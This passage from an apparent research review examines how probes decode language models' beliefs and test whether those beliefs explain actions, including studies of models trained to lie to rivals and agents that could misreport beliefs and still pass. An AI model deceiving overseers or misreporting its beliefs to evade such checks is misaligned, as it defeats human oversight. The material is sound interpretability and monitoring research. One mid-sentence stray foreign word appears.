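Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise. On the held-out states, the rise in *I* cancels most of the fall in *R*, so expected local regret hardly changes.

### Is the uncertainty the model's or the probe's?

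The prompt showed the model's position, so it would be strange for the model to be as unsure of it as the decoded belief suggests. A transformer can attend to earlier parts of its input, so it doesn't have to keep an exact copy of its position in the last few tokens, where the probes read. The decoded belief could therefore be vague even if the model could locate itself perfectly.

The table contains some evidence for this. The model could not know which states the researchers had held out from the probes' training, yet the decoded uncertainty was far higher on those states. Calculated from the averages, the entropy before reasoning was about 1.1 on the states used in training and 2.8 on the held-out states. The held-out states may differ in other ways, but most of this gap probably comes from the probe.

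The model's own answers support the same conclusion. On 15 positions, Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes on the activations from the original decisions were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Some of the uncertainty may still be real, because the model made mistakes on another set of positions, chosen because it had failed there. When asked whether the key was next to it, it answered correctly only 67.4% of the time, though its most common answer over ten attempts was right 97% of the time.

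Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had been moved. Patching a single layer at the tokens their probes read had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. This would be expected if the model uses information directly from the grid tokens and the probes read a less precise copy of it.

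A vague probe also affects the regret. If a belief is spread over many cells, a move that is excellent from one cell may be useless from the next, so the expected values of the four moves tend to be closer together and *R* shrinks. Before reasoning, *R* was about 0.51 on the probes' training states and 0.32 on the held-out ones. The fall in *R* after reasoning came with a similar rise in entropy, so part of the fall may only reflect a vaguer probe.

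### What the fitted values add

The fitted values are another weakness. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the agent's state is known, *R* is positive exactly when the model chooses a move other than the one with the highest fitted value. A large *R* may therefore mean that the model chose badly according to its own values, or only that the researchers estimated those values incorrectly. Regret was lower after reasoning, when the fitted values also predicted the choices better, but either explanation would produce this pattern.

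The two sets of values also have no common unit, because the researchers fitted them separately. The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is therefore not a change measured on one scale. *R* fell each time the researchers repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how noisy the model's choices were, but these repeats do not give the two sets a common unit.

In a control experiment in a different maze, the accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on whose moves Okcu and colleagues used to fit the values. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45.4% of those moves. When they används the same activations but fitted the values to the moves of a planner that always took the shortest route, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained good information about how to reach the goal, which the model's behaviour did not reflect. This is better evidence of a gap than the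 regret figures, but like the result from the games, it is evidence about what information was available.

Some of the model's worst moves can be judged without fitted values. In three cases it walked into a wall and stayed where it was, though in all three it answered correctly, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Walking into a wall doesn't help anyone reach the goal, so only a false belief about the wall could have justified the move. But three cases are very few, and the model may not have used that knowledge when it chose.

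The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and repeatedly asked it six questions about the walls beside it, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, and an answer also went from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of these cases. In 161 cases the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it had all six answers right throughout. So false beliefs about its immediate surroundings do not explain many of the changes in its preferred move, though false beliefs about the route further ahead could.

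### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choices. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the prompt's original decision 0.13 to 0.17. They also inserted a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference 9.6% of the time.

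Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a site from which a probe could predict how decided the model was, and added a vector associated with a particular move. The model then made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens of reasoning raised the rate to 20.8%.

The researchers leave open whether the model uses the information at that site, since other edits might work. The edits also targeted the choice of move rather than the decoded location, so they don't test whether the belief used in the regret formula affects behaviour. The text experiments are ambiguous for a different reason. The borrowed reasoning describes a different position, and the model may have come to believe that description. If so, the edit changed its belief, and its move may have been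 sensible given the new belief.

### The inputs that the researchers supplied

Neither study decoded everything that the calculation needs.

| Input | Matrix games | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Probability that the opponent plays A, from a linear probe | Location, key and door, from probes |
| Available actions | A or B | Four moves |
| Expected outcomes | The payoff table in the prompt | The rules of the maze |
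| Utility | Points in the game | Values fitted to the model's own choices |

In both cases the researchers assumed that the model expected each action to have the consequences that the rules imply. But a model can misread a payoff table. If Llama thought A's payoff was 9.6 when it was 4.2, choosing A might have been the best action given its beliefs, yet the comparison would still have counted it as a failure to act on them.

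The two experiments differ more in their utilities. In one, the prompt told the models to maximise their points, so the points are a simple stand-in for what a principal wants, and a model that falls short of the best response serves that principal badly. In the maze, the values are only the model's own inferred preferences. Neither study involved a real person's interests or required anyone to work out what such a person would want.

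The probes also require access to activations, which the companies selling the most capable models do not give outsiders. Both teams therefore decoded beliefs only from open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, which are well behind frontier models. Sobotka and colleagues did test some commercial models using the beliefs they stated in words. For GPT-5.4 mini, a more capable model, acting on its stated belief would have raised the expected payoff in only 8.5% of the simplest games, which had two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

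## Reading beliefs about the situation from activations

In both experiments, the hardest question was to what extent the decoded belief was the model's own. The answer depends a lot on how researchers build a probe and what they train it to predict.

Arghal and colleagues summarise earlier probing of this kind. In 2023, Li and colleagues showed that a GPT model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, and Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could read it. A year later, Gurnee and Tegmark found similar linear representations of space and time in language models trained on ordinary text.

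### Building the probe

In the server example, the proposition to decode is that the disk is failing. The researchers need many sessions in which they know the state of the disk, perhaps because they set up the servers themselves. From each session they record the activations at one layer and one token, a list *h* of perhaps several thousand numbers, and attach a label: 1 if the disk was failing and 0 if it was healthy. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which outputs

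*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *c*))),

where *w*·*h* is a weighted sum of the activations. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until failing disks get high probabilities and healthy disks get low ones. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorising the training sessions.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used this method on medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one, and asked four small models whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded activations at the last token of the question, in every second layer, then trained linear probes on 400 questions and tested them on the other 100. They kept both versions of each question in the same set. In the server example, the test sessions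 should likewise involve new servers with new logs, not just later moments from the training sessions.

Researchers have to find the right layer and token by trial. Arghal and colleagues tried three layers of gpt-oss-20b, and the middle one gave the most accurate map of the grid. Mishra and colleagues reported the best layer for each condition, but they chose it using the test questions, which slightly inflates the results. Most researchers read the last token, a practice Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). In "Boston is in the US.", the last token is the full stop, and the model's judgement of whether the sentence is true may not be represented there.

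They also object to probes that allow only "true" and "false". Some of their test statements are invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so a model can have no information about them. A probe with two labels has to classify such a statement as true or false, so they add a third label, "neither". The same problem arises with an agent that has never considered the disk. An output of 0.5 might mean that the agent is unsure, that it has no view, or that it has a belief the probe cannot detect.

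### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually score probes by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every output by ten would not change it. But belief-relative regret depends on the probabilities themselves. For example, the best action for the server changes at a credence of 0.041.

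Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test a probe on 1,000 sessions. It outputs 0.01 in 600 sessions, 48 of which have failing disks, and 0.99 in the other 400, 2 of which have healthy disks. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is right in 950 sessions, so it is 95% accurate. But disks fail in 8% of the sessions where it outputs 0.01. Suppose also that the agent knows this and, in each of those sessions, has a credence of 0.08 that the disk is failing.

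| Credence that the disk is failing | Upgrade now | Back up first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (probe's output) | 9.00 | 5.98 | Upgrade now |
| 0.08 (agent's credence) | 2.00 | 5.84 | Back up first |

An agent that sensibly backs up would fail the test with a regret of 3.02, while one that recklessly upgrades would pass despite a real regret of 3.84.

A probe is calibrated if its outputs match actual frequencies. For example, disks should fail in 8% of the sessions where it outputs 0.08. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts the outputs into bins and averages the gap between the mean output and the actual frequency in each bin. Mishra and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as good, and found that the raw outputs of their own probes were severely miscalibrated. The invented probe has a calibration error of only 0.044 but still reverses the verdict in 600 sessions,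 so a probe needs to be accurate near the credence at which the best action changes, as well as on average.

Platt scaling improves calibration by fitting a logistic curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using a separate set of labelled cases. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that never decreases, but needs more data. Researchers can also choose a probe for the accuracy of its probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probe's output and the label. A more complex probe may be less well calibrated. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), small neural networks trained on 600 examples had much higher calibration error than linear probes, probably because they overfitted.

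The output also depends on the share of failing disks in the training data. If half of the training disks were failing, an ambiguous log might get an output of 0.5. But if only 1 disk in 50 fails in normal use, the credence for the same log should be 0.02, which makes upgrading the best action instead of the worst. Researchers often balance their training cases, so they need to correct for the difference in failure rates before using the output as a credence.

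### The label problem

So far we have judged the probe by whether its output matches the state of the disk, but the test needs the agent's belief about the disk. If the agent is wrong in 4% of sessions, a probe that decoded the agent's beliefs perfectly would match the disk only 96% of the time, while a probe that always matched the disk would be wrong about the agent's belief in the other 4%.

Training on the truth favours the second probe. The activations may contain traces of the error log as well as the agent's conclusion from it, and a probe can learn to interpret the log better than the agent did. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.01 that the disk is failing, upgrades, and loses the data. Its regret is zero. If the probe instead outputs 0.97 based on the log, the calculated regret is about 91, and an honest mistake looks like sabotage. This is especially bad because investigators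 will mostly examine sessions that went wrong, where mistaken beliefs are much more common.

Calibration doesn't solve this, since researchers normally calibrate against the truth as well. Suppose the agent is overconfident, and disks fail 20% of the time when its credence in failure is 0.01. A perfectly calibrated probe would output 0.20 in those sessions, which corrects the overconfidence that explains the agent's choice and gives upgrading a regret of 15.6.

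Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the general mistake as treating the researchers' labels as if they were the model's. We can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but that does not tell us what a model believes about where Bissau is. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on labelled statements and then describes them as able to detect whether the model believes a new statement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more cautious and warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

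*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closer to what the test needs. Dies and colleagues turn probe outputs for 12 models into probabilities and check whether the probability of a claim is consistent with its probability given another claim. Almost no pairs were exactly consistent, but the typical adjustment needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject, so the outputs behave roughly like probabilities. But a probe that tracked the truth rather than the model's opinions could also pass this check, and Dies and colleagues call the outputs estimates of support, not direct observations of the model's credences.

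### Training on cases where the model is wrong

The obvious remedy is to take the training labels from the model's own answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar by running each question 50 times and training a probe on the share of correct answers. In the server example, researchers could run many copies of a session, ask the agent in each how likely the disk is to be failing, and train a probe on its answers. They should ask for a probability rather than a yes or no, because an agent that thinks failure is 60% likely might say "yes" every time.

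This works only where the agent answers honestly, and a probe trained on honest sessions may fail on dishonest ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows such a failure. The prompt gave a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewarded it for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit always matched the answer the model was supposed to give. In conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of cases backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

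If two labels agree in every training case, one cannot tell from the data which of them the probe has learned. Someone who saw only the score of 0.006 might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but the other probe could still read it. The comparison is imperfect because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may also have been reading a retained copy of the text.

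For the server, the researchers therefore need sessions that separate the truth, the agent's belief and its answer:

| Session | State of the disk | Agent's belief | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | Failing | Failing | Failing |
| Honest mistake | Failing | Healthy | Healthy |
| Lie | Failing | Failing | Healthy |

Researchers cannot tell from the first kind of session which column the probe has learned, and that kind is likely to be by far the most common. When the agent makes an honest mistake, its belief differs from the truth. Researchers can produce such mistakes by giving the agent a false report that the disk is healthy, or by finding questions that it consistently gets wrong. Jayabahu's training shows one way to produce lies, in which the agent's answer differs from its belief. Researchers should also keep some sessions of each kind out of training and check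 that the probe's output matches the agent's belief in all of them.

A probe trained with false reports might still learn only to repeat the report. The reports should therefore vary in how believable they are, so that the agent sometimes rejects them.

### Maps and plans in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues show what this kind of decoding can add to an analysis of behaviour. A model that moves away from its goal may be unable to find the way or may not be trying to. They first tried to tell these apart by the model's behaviour, using 300 random grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with ten runs on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 100% in grids without inner walls to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones, which suggests limited ability.

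They then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, so a large change in performance would have pointed to something other than ability. They found no significant change. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because if a mirrored grid was as likely to occur as the original, a preference for moving left would have helped about as often as it hurt, and the effects would have roughly cancelled out in the average.

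When the model needed a key to open a door on its route, it succeeded every time, so it could pursue a subgoal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

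This looks a little like a rival aim, but it could come from a false belief. The prompt explained at length that keys open doors and that a door might block the way, so the model may have thought it needed the key. Decoding whether it believed there was a door would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers decoded maps of the ordinary grids by giving their probe the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell at a time. In 11-by-11 grids, before the model reasoned, a small neural network was right about 75% of the time and a linear probe less than 40%. This comparison cannot show that the model encodes the map non-linearly, as the researchers conclude, because in a linear probe with these inputs the activations add the same amount to a label's score for every cell, so the probe cannot use them to tell one cell from another.

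The decoded maps were imprecise. In the 11-by-11 grids, according to Arghal and colleagues' figures, the probe recognised 85% of the cells that held the agent, but only 21% of the cells it labelled "agent" actually held it. It therefore marked about four cells per grid as the agent's position. Some of this imprecision may come from the training, in which the researchers repeated the rarer kinds of cell until all kinds were equally common. This encourages a probe to label too many cells as agents or goals. The labels also came from the true grid, so an error in a decoded map could come from the model or the probe.

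The maps' overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, and the probe now marked about eleven cells as the agent's position. But the model's next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning gave better results, but accuracy was low, at 7.3% for five moves.

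Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time. Beating that rate is weak evidence, though, because routes often continue in the same direction. Making the decoder larger did not consistently help, which is better evidence that it was reading a plan and not solving the maze itself. The decoder also avoids the label problem, because its labels were the moves the model actually made. The researchers think reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the immediate choice.

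### When to take the reading

The timing of the reading therefore matters. Arghal and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with maps decoded from before it. The earlier maps were clearer, but the model's beliefs about the grid may have changed during the reasoning.

A model's answer can also be settled long before it appears in the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Theater*, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from its activations up to any point in its reasoning. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had another language model predict the final answer from the reasoning text so far.

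On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly easier questions, the probes and the forced answers were accurate early, well before the reader of the text could predict the answer. In one case, the probe assigned over 90% probability to one answer as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged gradually, and all three methods improved together. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker for gpt-oss.

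Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe on a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to held-out MMLU questions 31.9% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to weight most, reached 88.0%. An investigator who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model's answer was not yet determined.

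However, predicting a model's answer is not quite the same as measuring its credence. A model with a credence of 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C may choose B almost every time. A well-calibrated predictor of its answer would then give B a probability near 1, which is far too high to use as the model's credence when calculating regret.

The test should use the agent's belief at the last moment when it could still have acted differently. If the agent decides to upgrade the server and then reads a warning about the disk, judging it by its belief before the warning would excuse its failure to reconsider. Using a belief decoded after the upgrade would be unfair to the agent, because by then it may have seen the data disappear.

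But the agent's choice can shape its last belief. Suppose the agent settles on upgrading when its credence that the disk is failing is 0.10, then writes a paragraph arguing that the disk is probably fine, and ends with a credence of 0.02. Its regret is 5.8 when it settles on the upgrade and zero when it carries out the upgrade. If it learned nothing new in between, the final belief does little to justify the upgrade. The investigator should therefore take readings throughout the reasoning, using the last one to calculate regret and the earlier ones to see how the agent arrived at its final belief.

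The written reasoning does not reliably show when the belief changed. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 expressed second thoughts about half as often per step when the probe was confident throughout, so these remarks reflect uncertainty. But the remarks did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's output.

The blurred maps after reasoning suggest that the last reading may also be the hardest to take. An attention probe could help by using activations from the whole session, including those from when the agent first read the disk's log. But the more the probe relies on activations from the log, the more likely its output is to reflect what the log implied instead of what the agent concluded.

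## Whether a decoded state is a belief the model acts on

Suppose a probe decodes a probability of 0.10 that the server's disk is failing, and the agent upgrades without a backup, which gives a regret of 5.8. As in the games and the maze, the probe may have found information that did not influence the choice. If so, the regret is calculated from a probability that the agent did not use when it chose to upgrade.

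Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied very small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also decode the depth, the number of brackets open at that point, from the model's activations. Erasing the directions that encoded depth left the models just as accurate, even on harder versions of the task. Blocking a model's attention to the matching bracket reduced its accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. At first sight, the models encoded depth but did not use it to close brackets.

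Information can even be present in a model's final scores without affecting which answer it chooses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model scores two possible answers. The model always scores the first answer higher, so it never chooses the second, but the second answer's exact score depends on which answer is right. Anyone who saw both scores would therefore know the right answer.

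A probe can also miss information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

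### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a language model a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The standards might apply to the server as follows.

| Standard | A probe for disk failure that meets it | One that fails it |
|---|---|---|
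| Accuracy | When the log is unmistakable, it gives failing disks high probabilities and healthy disks low ones | It gives both about 0.5 |
| Coherence | It gives 0.9 to "the disk is failing" and 0.1 to "the disk is healthy" | It gives 0.9 to both |
| Uniformity | It also works for faults in the memory or the network | Each kind of fault needs its own probe |
| Use | What it reads helps determine whether the agent backs up | The agent would choose the same way without it |

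Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. The restriction is essential here because an investigator can reasonably expect the probe's output to match the truth when the logs are unmistakable, but not in the sessions that went wrong, where she is looking for mistaken beliefs.

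Accuracy is also too easy to achieve, because a probe can track some other property that coincides with truth on any set of settled facts, such as being something most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the statements included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They therefore met the accuracy standard on the original statements but badly failed the coherence standard.

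Uniformity across subjects matters least for this test. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. That is a problem for a general lie detector, but an investigator who only needs the agent's belief about a disk can train a probe for disks. She does need the probe to work equally well in ordinary and suspicious sessions. Jayabahu's probe did not, since it read the secret bit correctly with allies and backwards with rivals.

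Whether the model uses the decoded state matters most, because the test is supposed to explain an action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers changed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to be closer to false and the model then chose the newspaper, this would be evidence that the representation works as a belief. But they warn that use is hard to check, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. For example, a truthful model and a deceitful one would both benefit from more true beliefs, but would use them very differently.

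### Real but inconsistent beliefs

Requiring perfect coherence would exclude many beliefs that people plainly hold and act on, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

There is also some evidence that language models can act on inconsistent beliefs. Yamin and colleagues checked whether models' stated probabilities obeyed a rule of averaging. For example, a patient's probability of having diabetes should equal the average of the probability with high blood pressure and the probability without it, weighted by how likely the patient is to have high blood pressure. The language models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities did. But models that did well on the researchers' tests of whether beliefs explain choices did not necessarily do well on this one. An investigator who ignored a belief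 because it was inconsistent could therefore miss part of the explanation for a model's actions.

But the regret calculation needs a single probability for each state. Suppose the probe gives 0.10 to "the disk is failing" and 0.85 to "the disk is healthy", which implies a credence in failure of 0.15. Backing up is the best action at either credence, so the inconsistency is harmless. If the probe instead gives 0.02 and 0.90, the credence in failure is either 0.02, where upgrading is best, or 0.10, where backing up is best. So how much coherence to demand depends on the decision. The adjustments of a few percentage points that Dies and colleagues typically needed would be trivial for many choices, but could easily move a credence across the server's switch point.

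The investigator should also find out whether the inconsistency comes from the agent or the probe, which she could do by giving the agent the same log in two wordings. If the probe's output changes but the agent's choices do not, the probe is probably at fault. If both change, the agent's belief may really depend on the wording.

### Whether the choice adds information

Yamin and colleagues base their tests on two conditions that a reported belief should satisfy if it explains an agent's choices. Let *s* be 1 if the disk is failing and 0 if it is healthy, *p* the reported probability of failure, and *a* the action.

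The independence condition is that, once we know the reported belief, the action tells us nothing more about the true state:

P(*s* = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(*s* = 1 | *p*).

The reasoning is that the log can affect the agent's choice only through its belief. So among sessions with the same belief, any remaining differences in choice are random and cannot predict whether a disk is failing.

Suppose that in 1,000 sessions the reported belief is 0.10, and that 100 of the disks are failing.

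| Action | Sessions | Failing disks if the condition holds | Failing disks if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up first | 600 | 60 (10%) | 90 (15%) |
| Upgrade now | 400 | 40 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) |

In the last column, the agent backs up mostly when it should, so it must have information that the figure of 0.10 doesn't reflect. If its real credence was 0.025 in the 400 sessions where it upgraded, upgrading was the best action, even though its regret is 5.8 when calculated from the reported belief.

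The condition doesn't require the belief to be accurate, so it is a suitable check for a test that takes the agent's beliefs as given. If 20% of the disks had been failing after either action, an agent reporting 0.10 would be overconfident but would still satisfy the condition.

But an agent that reported a random number and then acted at random would satisfy it too. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity condition, under which choices must shift in a consistent direction as the belief rises. Let *d*ₐ = *U*(*a*, 1) − *U*(*a*, 0), which is how much better action *a* is when the disk is failing than when it is healthy. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* when its belief is *p*. Then for any two beliefs *p* < *p*′,

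the sum over actions of *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ ≤ the sum over actions of *q*ₐ(*p*′) × *d*ₐ.

As failure becomes more probable, the agent should move towards actions that are relatively better if the disk is failing. For the server, *d* is −100 for upgrading and −2 for backing up. If the agent backs up 20% of the time at a belief of 0.02, the sum is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−2) = −80.4. If it backs up 90% of the time at 0.10, the sum rises to −11.8, as it should. Yamin and colleagues don't assume they know the utilities, so they check whether any values of *d* make the sum rise. With only two actions, an agent fails their version only if it changes direction, for example by backing up more often at 0.10 than at 0.02 and then less often at 0.50.

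### The medical results

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of their four tasks used real patient data, on structural heart disease and on diabetes. The other two were about whether a crying infant had colic and whether a child had a fever, and used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

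The independence condition was violated in all 16 pairs of model and task, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the violations. To measure their size, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability, then added the model's choice and measured how much the error fell. It fell by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, so it is unclear whether the violations had any practical importance in the other eight. For DeepSeek-R1 on colic, adding the choice made the predictions slightly worse.

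Some of the violations may come from noise rather than from knowledge the models failed to report. When the researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly, its stated probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. If a model's answers scatter around a stable credence and its choices depend on that credence, the choices will contain information that any single answer lacks.

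The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 pairs, the choices shifted in the same direction with every increase in the stated probability. Six more were consistent with a weaker version, which allows some increases to leave the choices unchanged. The one clear violation, by Llama on the fever task, was small.

In the test by Yamin and colleagues, an agent that satisfies both conditions behaves, on the cases tested, like some nearly rational agent that really holds the reported belief. They describe this result as closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it, and say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. They also prove that no such test can establish more than this if the only evidence is reported beliefs, choices and true states, and nothing is known about the agent's utility.

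### The same conditions for decoded beliefs

The conditions apply to any way of eliciting a belief, so an investigator can use a probe's output as *p*. She needs many sessions in which she knows the true state of the disk. She groups sessions with similar outputs, checks whether disks within each group fail equally often after each action, and checks whether the agent backs up more often as the output rises. She could do this for probes at several layers and tokens, since for the best candidates, the agent's choice should add little information about the disk beyond the probe's output.

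A noisy probe will violate the independence condition for the same reason a noisy answer does, even if the agent acts on exactly the belief the probe was meant to read. A violation therefore shows that the probe's output is an inadequate summary, but not that the agent used something else entirely.

A probe can also satisfy the independence condition without reading the agent's belief, which is more worrying. Suppose the probe has learned to interpret the log perfectly, which is a risk when researchers train it on whether disks actually fail. Two kinds of log, one alarmingly worded and one plain, both imply a 10% failure rate, so the probe returns 0.10 for each. The agent always backs up after the alarming log and always upgrades after the plain one. Since 10% of disks fail after either action, the independence condition holds. But the agent's credences might be 0.30 and 0.01, in which case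 the probe is wrong about both. In general, if the probe's output contains everything the log implies about the disk, the agent's choice cannot add any information, however the agent made it.

A stricter check would catch this. If the agent's belief explains its choice, the wording of the log should not predict the *action* either among sessions with the same belief. Here it predicts the action perfectly. The investigator should restrict this check to features of the log that bear only on the disk, because other features could legitimately affect the choice, for instance by showing that the server holds nothing important.

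### Changing the belief

All these checks rely on correlations. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) also intervened. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. In one task, the prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, although the model had already learned that the answer was Paris. In the other, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to, as in "Tom asked his son to drive so that he could sleep." The models reasoned in text before giving a final answer.

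The researchers treated the representation of each candidate answer as a belief and measured its strength without training a probe. They took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". Then they recorded whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or London. Repeating this across layers and positions gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. Because the decoding uses no labels, this method largely avoids the label problem.

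The scores changed with the prompt in the expected ways. When the prompt contained no false claim, Gemma's median score for the right answer was 0.45 higher than for the wrong one. The difference was 0.34 when the prompt only mentioned the wrong answer in another context, and −0.35 when the prompt stated it as true. A false claim attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica had more effect than one attributed to an anonymous Reddit post. In both models, the answer that scored higher during the reasoning tended to be the model's final answer.

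To intervene, the researchers found an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They restarted the reasoning from that point and added the activation again at every tenth token, stopping before the final answer. They counted the intervention as a success if the model's preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction.

| Answer strengthened | Gemma, facts | Llama, facts | Gemma, pronouns | Llama, pronouns |
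|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or plausible | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Wrong or implausible | 85.4% | 75.5% | 67.3% | 82.6% |

These rates are well above the 50% expected by chance, and higher than most of the steering results in the games and the maze. But a success required only a shift in preference, so the model's answer may often have stayed the same. The researchers also compared their results with chance, not with the effect of adding a random vector. An activation that encodes "London" might also make the model more likely to say "London" without changing its belief about where Auriol worked.

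A difference of 0.45 between scores measures how much more easily one answer can be read from the activations than another. The scores are not credences, and the experiment provides no way to convert that difference into a probability that could go into the regret formula.

A numerical belief would allow a sharper experiment. If an agent serves the company, raising its credence in disk failure from 0.02 to 0.08 should make it choose a backup in most cases where it had chosen an upgrade, because the switch point lies between those values. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.02 should make little difference. We would not expect this pattern from a vector that merely brought backups to mind.

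### When steering has no effect

Steering can fail even when the agent uses the representation. The researchers may have steered in the wrong direction, since the direction that encodes truth can vary with the type of statement. They may have steered too weakly, or so strongly that they disrupted the model's other computations. The model may also keep several copies of the information and use the ones the researchers didn't change, as the patching results from the grid worlds suggest.

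In the bracket models, for example, erasing the directions for depth did not affect accuracy. But Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to, and found that the directions for depth and for the distance between brackets help guide attention. The models therefore probably use these directions. These models had only two layers and one attention head, and larger models have many more places for a second route.

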